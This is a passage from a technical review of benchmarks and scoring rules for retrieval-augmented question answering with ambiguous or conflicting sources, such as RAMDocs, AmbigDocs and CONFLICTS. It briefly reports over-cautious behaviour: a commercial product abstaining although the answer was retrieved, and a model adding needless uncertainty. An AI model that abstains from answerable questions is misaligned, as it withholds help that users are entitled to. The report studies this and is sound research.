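The document limit matters because 238 of the 500 sets have more than five documents. A model that receives only the first five can miss the only document that supports a valid answer, and one missing answer fails the question. Mistral-7B scored 9.2% on these larger sets and, by calculation, about 26% on the rest. The larger sets probably also have more valid answers, so the limit isn't the only reason for the difference.

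Two-way matching mainly helps short, single answers. If the gold answers are "February 17, 1963" and "February 25, 1956", the response "1963" matches the first because the gold answer contains it. The more complete response "1963; 1956" matches neither, because neither full date contains the response or appears in it. A very short response such as "February" would match both dates, so a single answer could occasionally pass a question that needs two.

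### Stronger models

No strict exact match score on RAMDocs appears to be available for the leading models of 2026. Researchers have used its documents with more capable models, but for a different task. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, used them to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro on removing contradictions from a set of claims. The aim is to keep as many claims as possible:

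maximise |F′|, where F′ is a subset of the claims F and all the claims in F′ can be true together

The QXR method uses a language model to check whether a set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QXR divides the set to find a small group of claims that can't all be true. It then deletes enough claims to break up every such group it has found, and repeats the process until the model finds no contradiction.

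This task is related to RAMDocs's original one, but success at it doesn't guarantee a true answer. Suppose the claims are that the basketball player was born in 1963, that he was born in 1998, that he won a college championship in 1982 and that he joined the Chicago Bulls in 1984. Deleting the 1998 claim alone resolves the contradiction, while keeping it would mean deleting the other three. Here the largest consistent set is also the true one. But if the documents gave only the two birth years, deleting either would leave one claim, and the two results would score equally under He and colleagues' objective.

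Another benchmark adapts RAMDocs to two languages. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) contains 300 examples in which Chinese and English documents may support different answers, and tests them with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. A program that extracted answers using fixed rules instead of a language model got a perfect score. The texts evidently follow such regular patterns that a high score on them is not evidence of good judgement about sources.

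Even an ideal model would probably score below 100% on RAMDocs. Three of the questions have no document labelled as correct. The benchmark also takes its gold answers from AmbigDocs, where a hand check found a wrong gold answer in 4 of 100 items. When a gold answer is wrong, a model loses part of the credit for the question under AmbigDocs's own scores, but under strict exact match a true response fails.

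## Do different scoring rules agree on which answer is best?

Scoring rules often disagree. RAMDocs's strict exact match can pass an answer that AmbigDocs places in its worst category and fail one that AmbigDocs counts as complete.

For the earlier question "In what year was Michael Jordan born?", the gold answers are 1963 for "Michael Jordan, basketball player" and 1956 for "Michael Jordan, professor", and the listed wrong answer is 1998. Once AmbigDocs's scorer removes the shared name, "basketball" and "player" identify one man and "professor" the other.

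| Answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Full answer | "Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963, and Michael Jordan the professor in 1956." |
| Year only | "1963" |
| Player only | "Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963." |
| Unnamed pair | "Michael Jordan was born in 1963 or 1956." |
| Added claim | The full answer, then "Others say 1998." |
| Added warning | The full answer, then "One page gives 1998 for the player, but that is wrong." |
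| Swapped years | "Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1956, and Michael Jordan the professor in 1963." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the basketball player or the professor?" |

Besides the scores from AmbigDocs and RAMDocs, the comparison includes precision, recall and F1 over sets of answers, which Wang and colleagues also used when they tested the parts of their debate method. If A is the set of answers in a response and G is the set of gold answers:

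precision = (number of answers in both A and G) / (number in A)

recall = (number of answers in both A and G) / (number in G)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a response contains false answers, and recall falls when it leaves out valid ones.

| Answer | Answer recall | EAR | AmbigDocs category | Precision | Recall | F1 | Strict exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
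| Full answer | 1 | 1 | Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Year only | 0.5 | 0 | Ambiguous | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Player only | 0.5 | 0.5 | Partial | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Unnamed pair | 1 | 0 | Merged | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Added claim | 1 | 1 | Complete | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | Fail |
| Added warning | 1 | 1 | Complete | 0.67 or 1 | 1 | 0.8 or 1 | Fail or pass |
| Swapped years | 1 | 1 | Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
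| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 | No answer | None | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The first value for the added warning applies if the scorer searches the whole response for years. The second applies if it reads only the years that the response presents as correct.

The answer with the swapped years gets top marks in every column, just like the full answer, although both its statements are false. Many evaluations use an even weaker rule, accepting a response if any gold answer appears in it. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this rule and describes it as common practice. Seven of the eight answers contain "1963", so only the clarifying question would fail.

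### Where the rules part ways

The unnamed pair passes strict exact match because it contains both gold years and not 1998. AmbigDocs gives it an EAR of 0 and classifies it as merged. This disagreement matters in practice because about a fifth of the answers in the original AmbigDocs tests were merged.

The added claim has the opposite result. It is complete in AmbigDocs but fails strict exact match, because AmbigDocs doesn't penalise false additions.

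The answer with the added warning is arguably the most helpful of the eight, especially for someone who has already seen the false page. But the scoring program that Lee, Eo and colleagues used for RAMDocs would mark it wrong because it contains "1998".

F1 gives the answer with the added claim 0.8 and the player-only answer 0.67, so it ranks a response containing a false year above one that is true but incomplete. Wang and colleagues argue for the opposite ranking when documents conflict.

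AmbigDocs's fourth score, Disambig-F1, would probably penalize the swap. Its reader model should extract 1963 from the swapped answer when asked for the professor's birth year, but the gold answer is 1956.

The choice of rule can also change which model ranks first. When Lee and colleagues gave models the gold documents plus search results, Mistral-7b scored higher than GPT-4 on EAR, but GPT-4 scored higher on answer recall and Disambig-F1 (0.222 against 0.199). Because GPT-4 answered only a sample of the questions, the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance.

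### AmbigQA's score catches the swap

AmbigQA came out four years before AmbigDocs, and its scoring already tied each answer to a reading, through the rewritten question that has to accompany it. For a predicted pair with rewritten question xᵢ and answer yᵢ, Min and colleagues define the credit as:

cᵢ = f(xᵢ, x̄ⱼ) if yᵢ matches gold answer j, and 0 if it matches none

Here x̄ⱼ is the gold rewrite for answer j, and f measures how similar the two rewrites are, from 0 to 1. If the system returns m pairs and there are n gold pairs:

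precision = Σ cᵢ / m

recall = Σ cᵢ / n

F1 combines the two as before. If f is always 1, the result is the ordinary F1 over answers in the table above. Min and colleagues' stricter version uses EDIT-F1 for f, which compares only the words that each rewrite adds to or removes from the original question.

A full answer could pair "In what year was Michael Jordan the basketball player born?" with 1963 and the same question about the professor with 1956, and both pairs would earn full credit. If the system swaps the years, it pairs the question about the basketball player with 1956. That year matches the professor's gold answer, so the scorer compares "basketball player" with "professor", which share no words, and gives no credit. The other pair fails in the same way, and the F1 drops from 1 to 0.

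The year-only answer and the unnamed pair also score 0, because they leave the question unchanged. The player-only answer scores 0.67 and the answer with the added claim scores 0.8, the same as under ordinary F1. AmbigQA's score therefore fixes the problem with names but still ranks an answer with a false addition above one with an omission.

Min and colleagues also tried BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share. It would be poor at catching the swap, because the two rewritten questions differ only in the words that identify the man. EDIT-F1 can instead give a correct rewrite no credit. A rewrite that adds "Berkeley scientist" identifies the professor but scores zero, because it shares no added words with the gold rewrite.

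A perfect score isn't a realistic target either. Min and colleagues compared the answers of annotators who had worked independently on the same questions and found an F1 of only 60.8 out of 100. On 50 questions that a second round of annotators had checked, they compared their own answers with the annotators' and found an F1 of 89.0.

Scores that tie answers to entities also need data with the entities labelled. *CORG*, by Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues, leaves out entity recall and EAR on a second dataset, ConflictQA, because it has no such labels.

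### What should a false answer cost?

Some newer rules give partial credit but subtract points for false answers. Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable RAG*, have a language model grade list answers by starting at 1 and taking off an equal amount for every missing and every extra item. With L gold items, this is:

score = max(0, 1 − (missing items + extra items) / L)

The player-only answer omits one of two years and scores 0.5. The added claim also scores 0.5 if the grader counts 1998 as an extra item. An omission and a falsehood therefore carry the same penalty, which depends on the number of gold answers. One false year takes off half the score when there are two gold answers and a tenth when there are ten.

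Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, score correctness and completeness separately. Their benchmark has 500 questions about roughly 500,000 synthetic documents from an invented company. One model call decides whether a response is correct, which allows extra detail but no factual conflict with the gold answer. Other calls check the gold facts one at a time, and completeness is the share of them that the response supports. The leaderboard combines the results:

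score = completeness if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise

This rule penalizes falsehoods more than omissions. The player-only answer would earn 0.5 if the judge accepts an incomplete answer as correct. The answer with the swapped years would earn 0, and so would the answer with the added claim if the judge treats "Others say 1998" as a conflict.

Scoring correctness and completeness separately can also reveal differences between systems. Sun and colleagues compared a standard keyword search with an agent that explored the files using command-line tools. The keyword search scored higher on correctness (68.8% against 60.6%), but the agent scored higher on completeness (61.1% against 56.0%). Which system is better depends on whether a user minds incorrect answers or missing facts more.

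These rules also give a model different reasons to guess. Suppose a model has correctly given the player's year and knows that there is a second gold answer, for the professor. It has found a possible year for the professor that is right with probability *q*. If it adds this year with the professor's name, its expected score changes as follows:

| Rule | Score without the year | Expected score with it | Worth adding if *q* is above |
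|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5*q* | 0 |
| Strict exact match | 0 | *q* | 0 |
| F1 over answers | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.5*q* | 1/3 |
| Equal deductions for missing and extra items | 0.5 | *q* | 1/2 |
| Completeness if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | *q* | 1/2 |

Strict exact match rewards adding even a wild guess here, because a response with one year missing has already failed. F1 rewards adding a year with at least a one-in-three chance of being correct. None of the five rules requires more than an even chance.

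Wang and colleagues' view that a model may do better to omit uncertain answers implies a higher threshold. If an omission costs 1 point and a false statement costs *k* points, leaving out the professor's year costs 1 point. Adding a wrong year costs 1 + *k*, because the right one is still missing. Adding the year is therefore worthwhile when:

(1 − *q*) × (1 + *k*) < 1, which is the same as *q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

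When a falsehood and an omission carry the same penalty, the threshold is one half, as in Hasson and colleagues' rule. If the penalty for a falsehood is three times as large, the model should be at least 75% sure, and if it is nine times as large, at least 90% sure.

The scoring rules discourage guessing even less when a model has found no valid answer. All five give a response with no answers a score of 0, and none scores a false answer below 0, so guessing can't lower the score.

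### Separating refusals from errors

Another way to handle this is to label the outcome instead of scoring it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, put every response to a question with one right answer into one of four categories. If the question is about the basketball player and a false document gives 1998, the labels are:

| Response | Label |
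|---|---|
| 1963 | Gold: the correct answer |
| 1998 | Hijack: the planted false answer |
| "I don't know" | Abstention |
| 1971 | Drift: any other answer |

Two models can repeat the planted answer about equally often but differ widely in how often they abstain or drift. With both correct and false documents in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B gave the planted answer 21.2% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 21.0%. Qwen abstained in 36.0% of cases and drifted in 23.8%, while GPT-OSS abstained in 19.5% and drifted in 41.0%. Some of GPT-OSS's drift came from a length limit that cut its responses short.

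Lee and Kim's scorer flags any answer that contains both the gold answer and the planted one, then scores it by whichever comes first. It would count "1963, though others say 1998" as gold and "Not 1998, as one page claims, but 1963" as a hijack, although the second is the better answer. The share of flagged answers varied by two orders of magnitude between models, so this rule affects some models far more than others.

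The strictness of the matching affected accuracy scores more than comparisons between clean and misleading documents. Accepting a gold answer inside a longer phrase raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 percentage points, but it changed the measures of how each model's answers shifted between the two kinds of documents by at most 2 points.

Counting abstentions separately can also help show why a system fails. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes pilot tests of a commercial product in which a third of the failures were abstentions even though the retrieved text contained the answer. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted these as errors without showing that the product was too cautious.

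None of the four labels suits a clarifying question, which is neither an answer nor a refusal to help. It earns no credit under the scores in the first comparison. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) instead uses an ambiguity-detection F1 that gives credit for an ambiguous question only when the model asks for clarification, so the clarifying question would be the only one of the eight answers to earn any. Llama2-7b scored 0 on this measure on all five datasets when the researchers prompted it directly, without training it to ask. A model that always gave the full answer to ambiguous questions would also score 0.

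### What a model judge repairs

Many of these problems come from string matching. A language model judge can fix some of them because it can recognise paraphrases and detect that "but that is wrong" rejects the answer 1998.

Different scoring rules can give the same answers very different scores. Hasson and colleagues tested one version of their system on 100 questions about US congressional hearings. It scored 31.0 out of 100 on exact match, 59.4 on word-level F1, and 83.5 and 77.5 when judged by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The judges' scores are probably more accurate, since exact match marks an answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference answer.

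The two judges disagreed far more about GraphRAG, an existing system that Hasson and colleagues tested on the same questions. GPT-4.1 gave it 35.5 and Gemini gave it 14.0. One possible reason is that the judge's instructions allow partial credit for some unclear answers but don't set the amount. Both judges still ranked GraphRAG last on these questions. On 150 questions about company filings, the judges disagreed about first place, but the leading systems were within 2 points of each other and the margins of error were over 6 points.

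A judge can also lose information that string matching would have kept. Before grading, Hasson and colleagues have a model reduce each response to its final answer, without any reasoning. This would probably remove the warning about 1998, as it should, but it might also shorten the full answer to "1963 and 1956", making it identical to the unnamed pair. The answer with swapped years would then become "1956 and 1963", and a judge comparing sets of years could not detect the mistake.

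Judges also follow whatever policy their prompt sets, and the policies differ:

- The judge in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) accepts relevant extra context but treats a partial list with wrong items mixed in as an error. It would probably pass the added warning.
- The one in *RENDER* (2026) rejects answers that lack required detail, such as "John" for "John Smith", and has instructions to choose "incorrect" when in doubt.
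- Both mark refusals as incorrect, so a clarifying question would probably fail.

The same response could therefore pass one judge and fail another even if neither made a mistake.

Sun and colleagues took several steps to make their judge more reliable. They left the list of gold facts out of the call that decides correctness, and the correctness verdict out of the calls that check facts, so that one error is less likely to cause another. They also removed citations before grading, because their format might influence the judge. However, GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers in their experiments, and a model may be less likely to detect a mistake that it would make itself.

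*RENDER* had an independent model regrade a sample of 600 responses with the same prompt. Agreement between the two judges is limited evidence that the grades are right, because both may make the same error if the prompt causes it. Comparison with a person's judgments is better evidence, and AmbigDocs's simple word-matching labels did well on that test.

### What would rank all eight answers sensibly?

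A scoring rule has to record which person each year belongs to, or it can't separate the full answer from the one with swapped years. It also has to distinguish years asserted in the response from years only mentioned there, or it will treat the warning about 1998 as the claim itself. And it has to specify how heavily to penalize a falsehood relative to an omission, because that determines whether the player-only answer ranks above the one with the added claim.

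A simple rule with these properties would compare statements, each consisting of a person and a year. For *m* gold statements:

score = (gold statements asserted − *k* × false statements asserted) / *m*

A year without a person earns nothing here, and a year that the response rejects doesn't count as asserted. "Others say 1998" is a borderline case. If leaving the claim unchallenged counts as asserting it, the scores are:

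| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 1 |
| Added warning | 1 | 1 |
| Player only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added claim | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Year only | 0 | 0 |
| Unnamed pair | 0 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped years | −1 | −3 |

The full answer now scores far higher than the one with swapped years, and the player-only answer ranks above the one with the added claim for any *k* above 1. A penalty of 3 may be too harsh for "Others say 1998", which leaves the reader with both correct years and some doubt about one of them. A benchmark could penalize a false claim less when the response attributes it to someone else than when it states the claim as fact.

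The documents alone aren't enough to compare the three answers tied at 0. The year-only answer is useful if most people who ask mean the basketball player. Its credit could be the share of users who mean him, but AmbigDocs and RAMDocs don't include that data. The value of a clarifying question depends on what the model does with the reply, so a fair test has to simulate another turn and subtract a penalty for the user's effort, as Berant and colleagues do. The unnamed pair of years at least shows that there are two possible answers, but Lee and colleagues would rank it below the other two because it may mislead.

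Scoring statements also makes a list of wrong answers less important. If the player was born in 1963, any other birth year for him is false, so a response that gives 1971 loses points even though nobody listed that year in advance. Strict exact match would miss this error. It would also fail a response that correctly adds that an American football player called Michael Jordan was born in 1998, because that year is on the list. A rule based on statements can treat this as a claim about a third man. If no gold statement covers him, the rule should neither reward nor penalise the claim unless someone checks it.

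String matching cannot reliably turn free text into statements of this kind, so the rule would need a model judge, which would make errors of its own. The eight answers would be a simple first test of such a judge. It should at least score the answer with swapped years below the full answer, and the answer with the added warning above the one with the added claim.

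## Can models recognise why their sources disagree?

A model that recognises why its sources disagree can choose whether to combine their answers or leave one out. Models often recognise the reason, but not reliably. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right conflict type for 70.0% of test queries from CONFLICTS, a benchmark in which Cattan and colleagues labelled search results by why they differ. The benchmark contains only five cases of misinformation, so the model's ability to recognise it is much harder to judge.

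### What CONFLICTS contains

CONFLICTS pairs 458 queries with real Google results, an average of 9.2 per query. Each result includes its web address, title, search preview, publication date if available, and the passage of up to 512 tokens that best matches the query. Two annotators and a reviewer worked on the labels.

| Conflict type | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 35.2% |
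| Complementary information | 115 | 25.1% |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | 25.1% |
| Outdated information | 62 | 13.5% |
| Misinformation | 5 | 1.1% |

The choice of queries largely explains this mix. Cattan and colleagues took 162 queries from a set of contested yes-or-no questions and 146 from SituatedQA, where the answers depend on time or place. Another 95 came from FreshQA, which tests knowledge of current facts. Only 55 came from Liu and colleagues' set of unambiguous questions, where a disagreement between two pages is more likely to come from an error.

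The 1.1% share is therefore not an estimate of how often a web search returns false answers. It may be too low even for these queries, because each query has only one label. If one page about a contested topic contains a factual error, the query presumably still counts as a conflict of opinion.

### Three scores for an answer

Cattan and colleagues asked models to answer each query and cite the search results for every sentence. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers in three ways:

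- Factual grounding is the share of factual sentences that the search results support.
- Answer recall measures whether the response includes the gold answer. It covers the 228 queries with a single correct answer, which are those labelled no conflict, outdated information or misinformation.
- Adherence to expected behaviour measures whether the response handles the disagreement in the way prescribed for its conflict type.

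The *Prison Break* response with both dates shows why the third score, for behaviour, is necessary. The response contains the gold answer, and a search result supports each date, so it could get full marks for recall and grounding and would lose marks only for behaviour.

To grade behaviour, the judge receives the query, the response, a description of the conflict type and a few good and bad examples. It then decides whether the response passes. Its decisions matched human judgements in 89 of 100 cases.

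For ambiguous questions, CONFLICTS is a looser test than AmbigDocs. It has no gold answers for complementary information, and the judge has no access to the search results, so the judge can check whether a response gives several answers but not whether any are missing.

### Predicting the conflict type

To test whether models could identify the conflict type, Cattan and colleagues gave them the query, the search results, and a definition of each type with one or two examples. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4o at 59.2%. A model that labelled every query "no conflict" would score 35.2%.

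*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompt. It used 52 queries to choose settings and reported results on the other 406. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3%.

On all 458 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.7%, 4.6 points below its published result. Google may have changed the model since 2025, and the original paper leaves some settings unclear, such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The fairest measure of progress is therefore the 8.6-point gap between the two models on identical inputs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.7% at its default reasoning level and 70.0% at its lowest, so more reasoning didn't help.

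The F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100, show which types were hardest:

| Conflict type | Test queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 143 | 60.9 | 71.8 |
| Complementary information | 102 | 59.7 | 68.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 102 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| Outdated information | 55 | 59.0 | 66.1 |
| Misinformation | 4 | 9.8 | 25.0 |

Ambiguous questions, such as the one about Michael Jordan, fall under complementary information. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an F1 of 68.3 on this type, which means it recognises many of these cases but confuses a substantial number with other types.

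The misinformation score is very weak evidence of whether a model can recognise misinformation, because it depends on only four queries. A model would score 25.0 if it recognised one of the four and wrongly labelled three other queries as misinformation. Recognising a second would raise its score to 44.4. Overall accuracy is even weaker evidence, since a model that never used the misinformation label would lose only 1 percentage point.

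People also disagree about conflict types, so perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target for models. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two people reviewed the conflict type of each of 943 document sets, some of them from CONFLICTS, and agreed on 83%. They had seen a label suggested by language models, so they might have agreed less often without it.

Even the prompt's only example of misinformation is debatable. It is a source that gives Tel Aviv instead of Jerusalem as the capital of Israel. Many governments don't recognise Jerusalem as the capital, so a model could reasonably call this a conflict of opinion.

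Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 decision models, which give a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. When asked directly for the conflict type, these models scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Ten of them did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better, and the paid ones cost 4 to 39 times less.

Breaking the task into yes-or-no questions made all 11 models less accurate. One question asked whether the different answers could all be correct at once, which is close to Cattan and colleagues' own test for complementary information. Jev 1.13, a decision model, gave this an average probability of 0.81 for complementary queries, but also 0.69 for contested ones. With this method, it labelled 89 of the 102 contested queries as complementary. It seems to have classed answers as agreeing when each side merely had a point.

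Removing publication dates didn't significantly change the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash or any decision model, so the models probably recognised outdated pages from their content, such as the word "former" before a job title. Shuffling the results had a small effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, changing its label for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when the researchers reran the test unchanged.

### Noticing a conflict and naming its cause

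Because CONFLICTS has so few cases of misinformation, Khatri and colleagues made their own. They selected 96 queries labelled "no conflict" for which at least one search result contained the correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini suggested a plausible wrong answer for each, and the researchers swapped it into the title, preview and text of one result, leaving the others unchanged. A model should label the original set "no conflict" and the altered one "misinformation".

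| Label from Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original sets | Altered sets |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.1% | 52.1% |
| Another type of conflict | 21.9% | 19.8% |
| No conflict | 75.0% | 28.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash reported a conflict in 71.9% of the altered sets, calling it misinformation in 52.1% and another type of conflict in 19.8%. It chose those other types about as often when there was no planted answer. The swap mainly moved sets from "no conflict" to "misinformation", so when the model detected the false answer, it probably named the cause correctly in most cases. Its larger problem was the 28.1% of altered sets in which it reported no conflict.

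Some of these misses may have been unavoidable. If the researchers altered the only result that contained the correct answer, no other result would contradict the false answer, and the model would have to rely on its parametric knowledge. The false alarms also matter in practice, because a system that acted on them would raise doubts about a quarter of the questions on which its sources agreed.

Some decision models had more trouble identifying the cause. Elephant-1 reported a conflict in 40.6% of the altered sets and 16.7% of the originals, but labelled only 11.5% of the altered sets as misinformation. Even so, in random pairs of one altered and one original set, it gave the altered set the higher probability of misinformation 78% of the time. A system could catch more false answers by acting on this probability even when misinformation is not the most likely label, but it would also raise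 more false alarms.

*ConflictRAG* also reports a higher score for detecting conflicts than for classifying them. Its detector reached an F1 of 88.7% when deciding whether two documents conflicted, but chose the correct label out of four only 74.3% of the time. On documents for AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, the figures were 83.4% and 65.7%. The gap is partly because choosing among four labels is harder than choosing between two, and because F1 and accuracy are different measures.

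Naming the cause of a conflict still improved the answers. When the researchers removed this step and treated every conflict as a factual dispute, the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The system could still detect conflicts, but it tried to pick the most credible source even when the documents expressed different opinions or described different periods.

Evidence suggests that a model can also register a conflict internally without resolving it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of documents, some with conflicts and some without. They recorded the numbers the model computed at each stage of processing, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of input using only these numbers.

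For most conflict types, the classifier reached an AUC above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could identify conflicts caused by ambiguity or time from early stages of processing, but misinformation only from later ones. But Llama correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions involving misinformation. GPT-5, the best of the seven models tested, correctly answered 61.5%.

A successful classifier shows that the model contains information about the conflict, but not that the model uses it. The classifier may also rely on incidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as writing style.

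Yang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to document order. On ambiguous questions, which came from AmbigDocs, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the documents' measured influence on Llama's response, although each question had nearly three documents on average. A model that relies this heavily on one document will tend to miss the other readings, even if it has detected that the documents differ.

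### Does knowing the type improve the answer?

Cattan and colleagues compared four ways of prompting a model. In the first, the model received no information about the conflict type. In the second, the prompt described all five types, and the model had to classify the conflict and answer in one step. In the third, the model received the type it had predicted in an earlier step, and in the fourth, it received the true type from the annotators. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the expected behaviour.

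| Model | No type | Predicted type | Classify and answer together | True type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

Giving models the true type raised the score by about 24 points on average, and giving them the predicted type raised it by 9. The other scores hardly changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, factual grounding was 96.8% both with no type and with the true type, and answer recall fell from 92.1% to 91.7%. The models could already find the relevant facts, so the type mainly changed how they presented those facts.

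Most of the improvement came from contested questions. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning:

| Conflict type | No type | Predicted type | True type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

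Contested questions make up a quarter of the benchmark but account for about 62% of the total gain from using the true conflict type. With predicted types, they account for all of the gain, because the score for complementary information didn't change and the small gain on outdated information and misinformation didn't make up for the loss on queries without a conflict.

The 24-point average therefore overstates how much knowing the type helps with ambiguity and error. Knowing the true type raised this model's score by 11.4 points on complementary information and by 6.1 points on the combined category of outdated information and misinformation. Since 62 of the 67 queries in that category involve outdated information, the benchmark can't measure how much knowing the type helps a model reject a false source.

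Cattan and colleagues also read 40 of this model's failed responses. On complementary queries, its most common mistake was giving only one of the correct answers, as many models did on AmbigDocs. On contested questions, it often gave only one viewpoint or clearly favoured one. When the sources agreed or some were merely outdated, it often expressed unnecessary uncertainty.

### The 2026 rerun

Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, again without reasoning, on their 406 test queries. They used the same prompt for answers without a type, and added the type's definition and expected behaviour for answers with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, as in the original study, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged them again.

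| Information in the prompt | 2025 study | Rerun, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Rerun, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No type | 65.7 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Type predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| True type | 88.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

In the rerun, the model scored 87.9% without the type, almost the same as it had with the true type in 2025. The cause of this jump is unclear. Google may have changed the model, or the new judging prompt may have been more lenient. Khatri and colleagues note that their judge gave higher scores than the original one.

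A higher starting score leaves less room for improvement. The true type added 22.3 points for this model in 2025, but only 7.4 or 5.7 in the rerun, depending on the judge. A fairer comparison is the share of failures that the type removed:

share removed = (score with type − score without type) / (100 − score without type)

For the true type, this share was 65% in 2025, and 61% and 64% in the rerun. The rerun therefore supports the original finding that the true type helps, and the relative effect is about as large as before. The gain in points depends on how often the model fails without the label, so 24 points is not a general estimate of the benefit.

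The evidence that predicted types help is much weaker. They removed 27% of failures in 2025 and 31% in the rerun with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, those written with a predicted type scored slightly lower than those written without one, but the difference could be due to chance. The results for predicted types matter more in practice, because a deployed system never receives the true type and has to predict it.

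Better predictions may not help much either. Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted types 8.6 points more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but answers based on its predictions scored only 0.5 to 1.0 points higher. Answers based on types from 10 of the 11 decision models also scored about as well. This may be because many wrong labels are harmless. For example, a model that mistakes complementary information for agreement may still include every valid answer.

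Part of the benefit of giving the model the true conflict type may also come from the accompanying instructions. They describe how to respond to that type of conflict, and the judge grades the response against the same policy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of identifying the conflict type from the effect of providing these instructions.

Mishra and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in models that had learned to identify the conflict type themselves. They trained four openly available models to assess each document, name the conflict type and then answer, and tested them on 736 new examples. Giving these models the true type raised their behaviour score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.013 on average. That is below the 0.034 the researchers treated as noise, although the score rose in eight of nine comparisons. In models without this training, giving the true type lowered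 factual grounding by 0.238, whereas Cattan and colleagues had found almost no change, so a label can distract some models from citing their sources.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

To check their judges, Khatri and colleagues had two people grade 100 of the answers without seeing the judges' decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the two graders' combined verdict 92% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 87%. But about 90% of the answers passed, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often. Cohen's kappa was only 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also grading answers it had written itself and so may have been biased in their favour.

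Predicted types raise the score by 3.7 points with one judge and lower it by 1.5 with the other, a gap of about 5 points. With starting scores near 90%, disagreement on a small share of the answers is enough to reverse the result.

The larger human study by Mishra and colleagues suggests that model judges are least reliable on misinformation. Their panel of three language models agreed with people on 74.5% of all behaviour judgements (kappa 0.41), but on only 58.1% of those involving misinformation (kappa 0.149, close to chance). People agreed with each other on 86.4% of misinformation cases, so the task was not too vague to judge.

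Scores from the two benchmarks also reflect different policies. Mishra and colleagues expect a model to correct a false claim and briefly explain why it is wrong. A response that gives only the true premiere date of *Prison Break* follows Cattan and colleagues' policy but could fail on Mishra and colleagues' benchmark.

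## Which methods keep the valid answers and drop the false one?

No method yet appears to reliably keep the valid answers and drop the false one. The most direct attempt is MADAM-RAG, published by Wang and colleagues with RAMDocs. It scored higher than a plain prompt with all three models they tested, but it answered only 26% to 34% of the RAMDocs questions correctly. Other methods group the documents, rate them, look for contradictions between answers, or train the model to reason about conflicts. Most of these address only one of the two tasks.

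### One agent per document

MADAM-RAG stands for "multi-agent debate for ambiguity and misinformation in RAG". Each agent is a separate call to the same language model. The method has four steps:

1. Each agent receives the question and one document, and gives an answer with an explanation.
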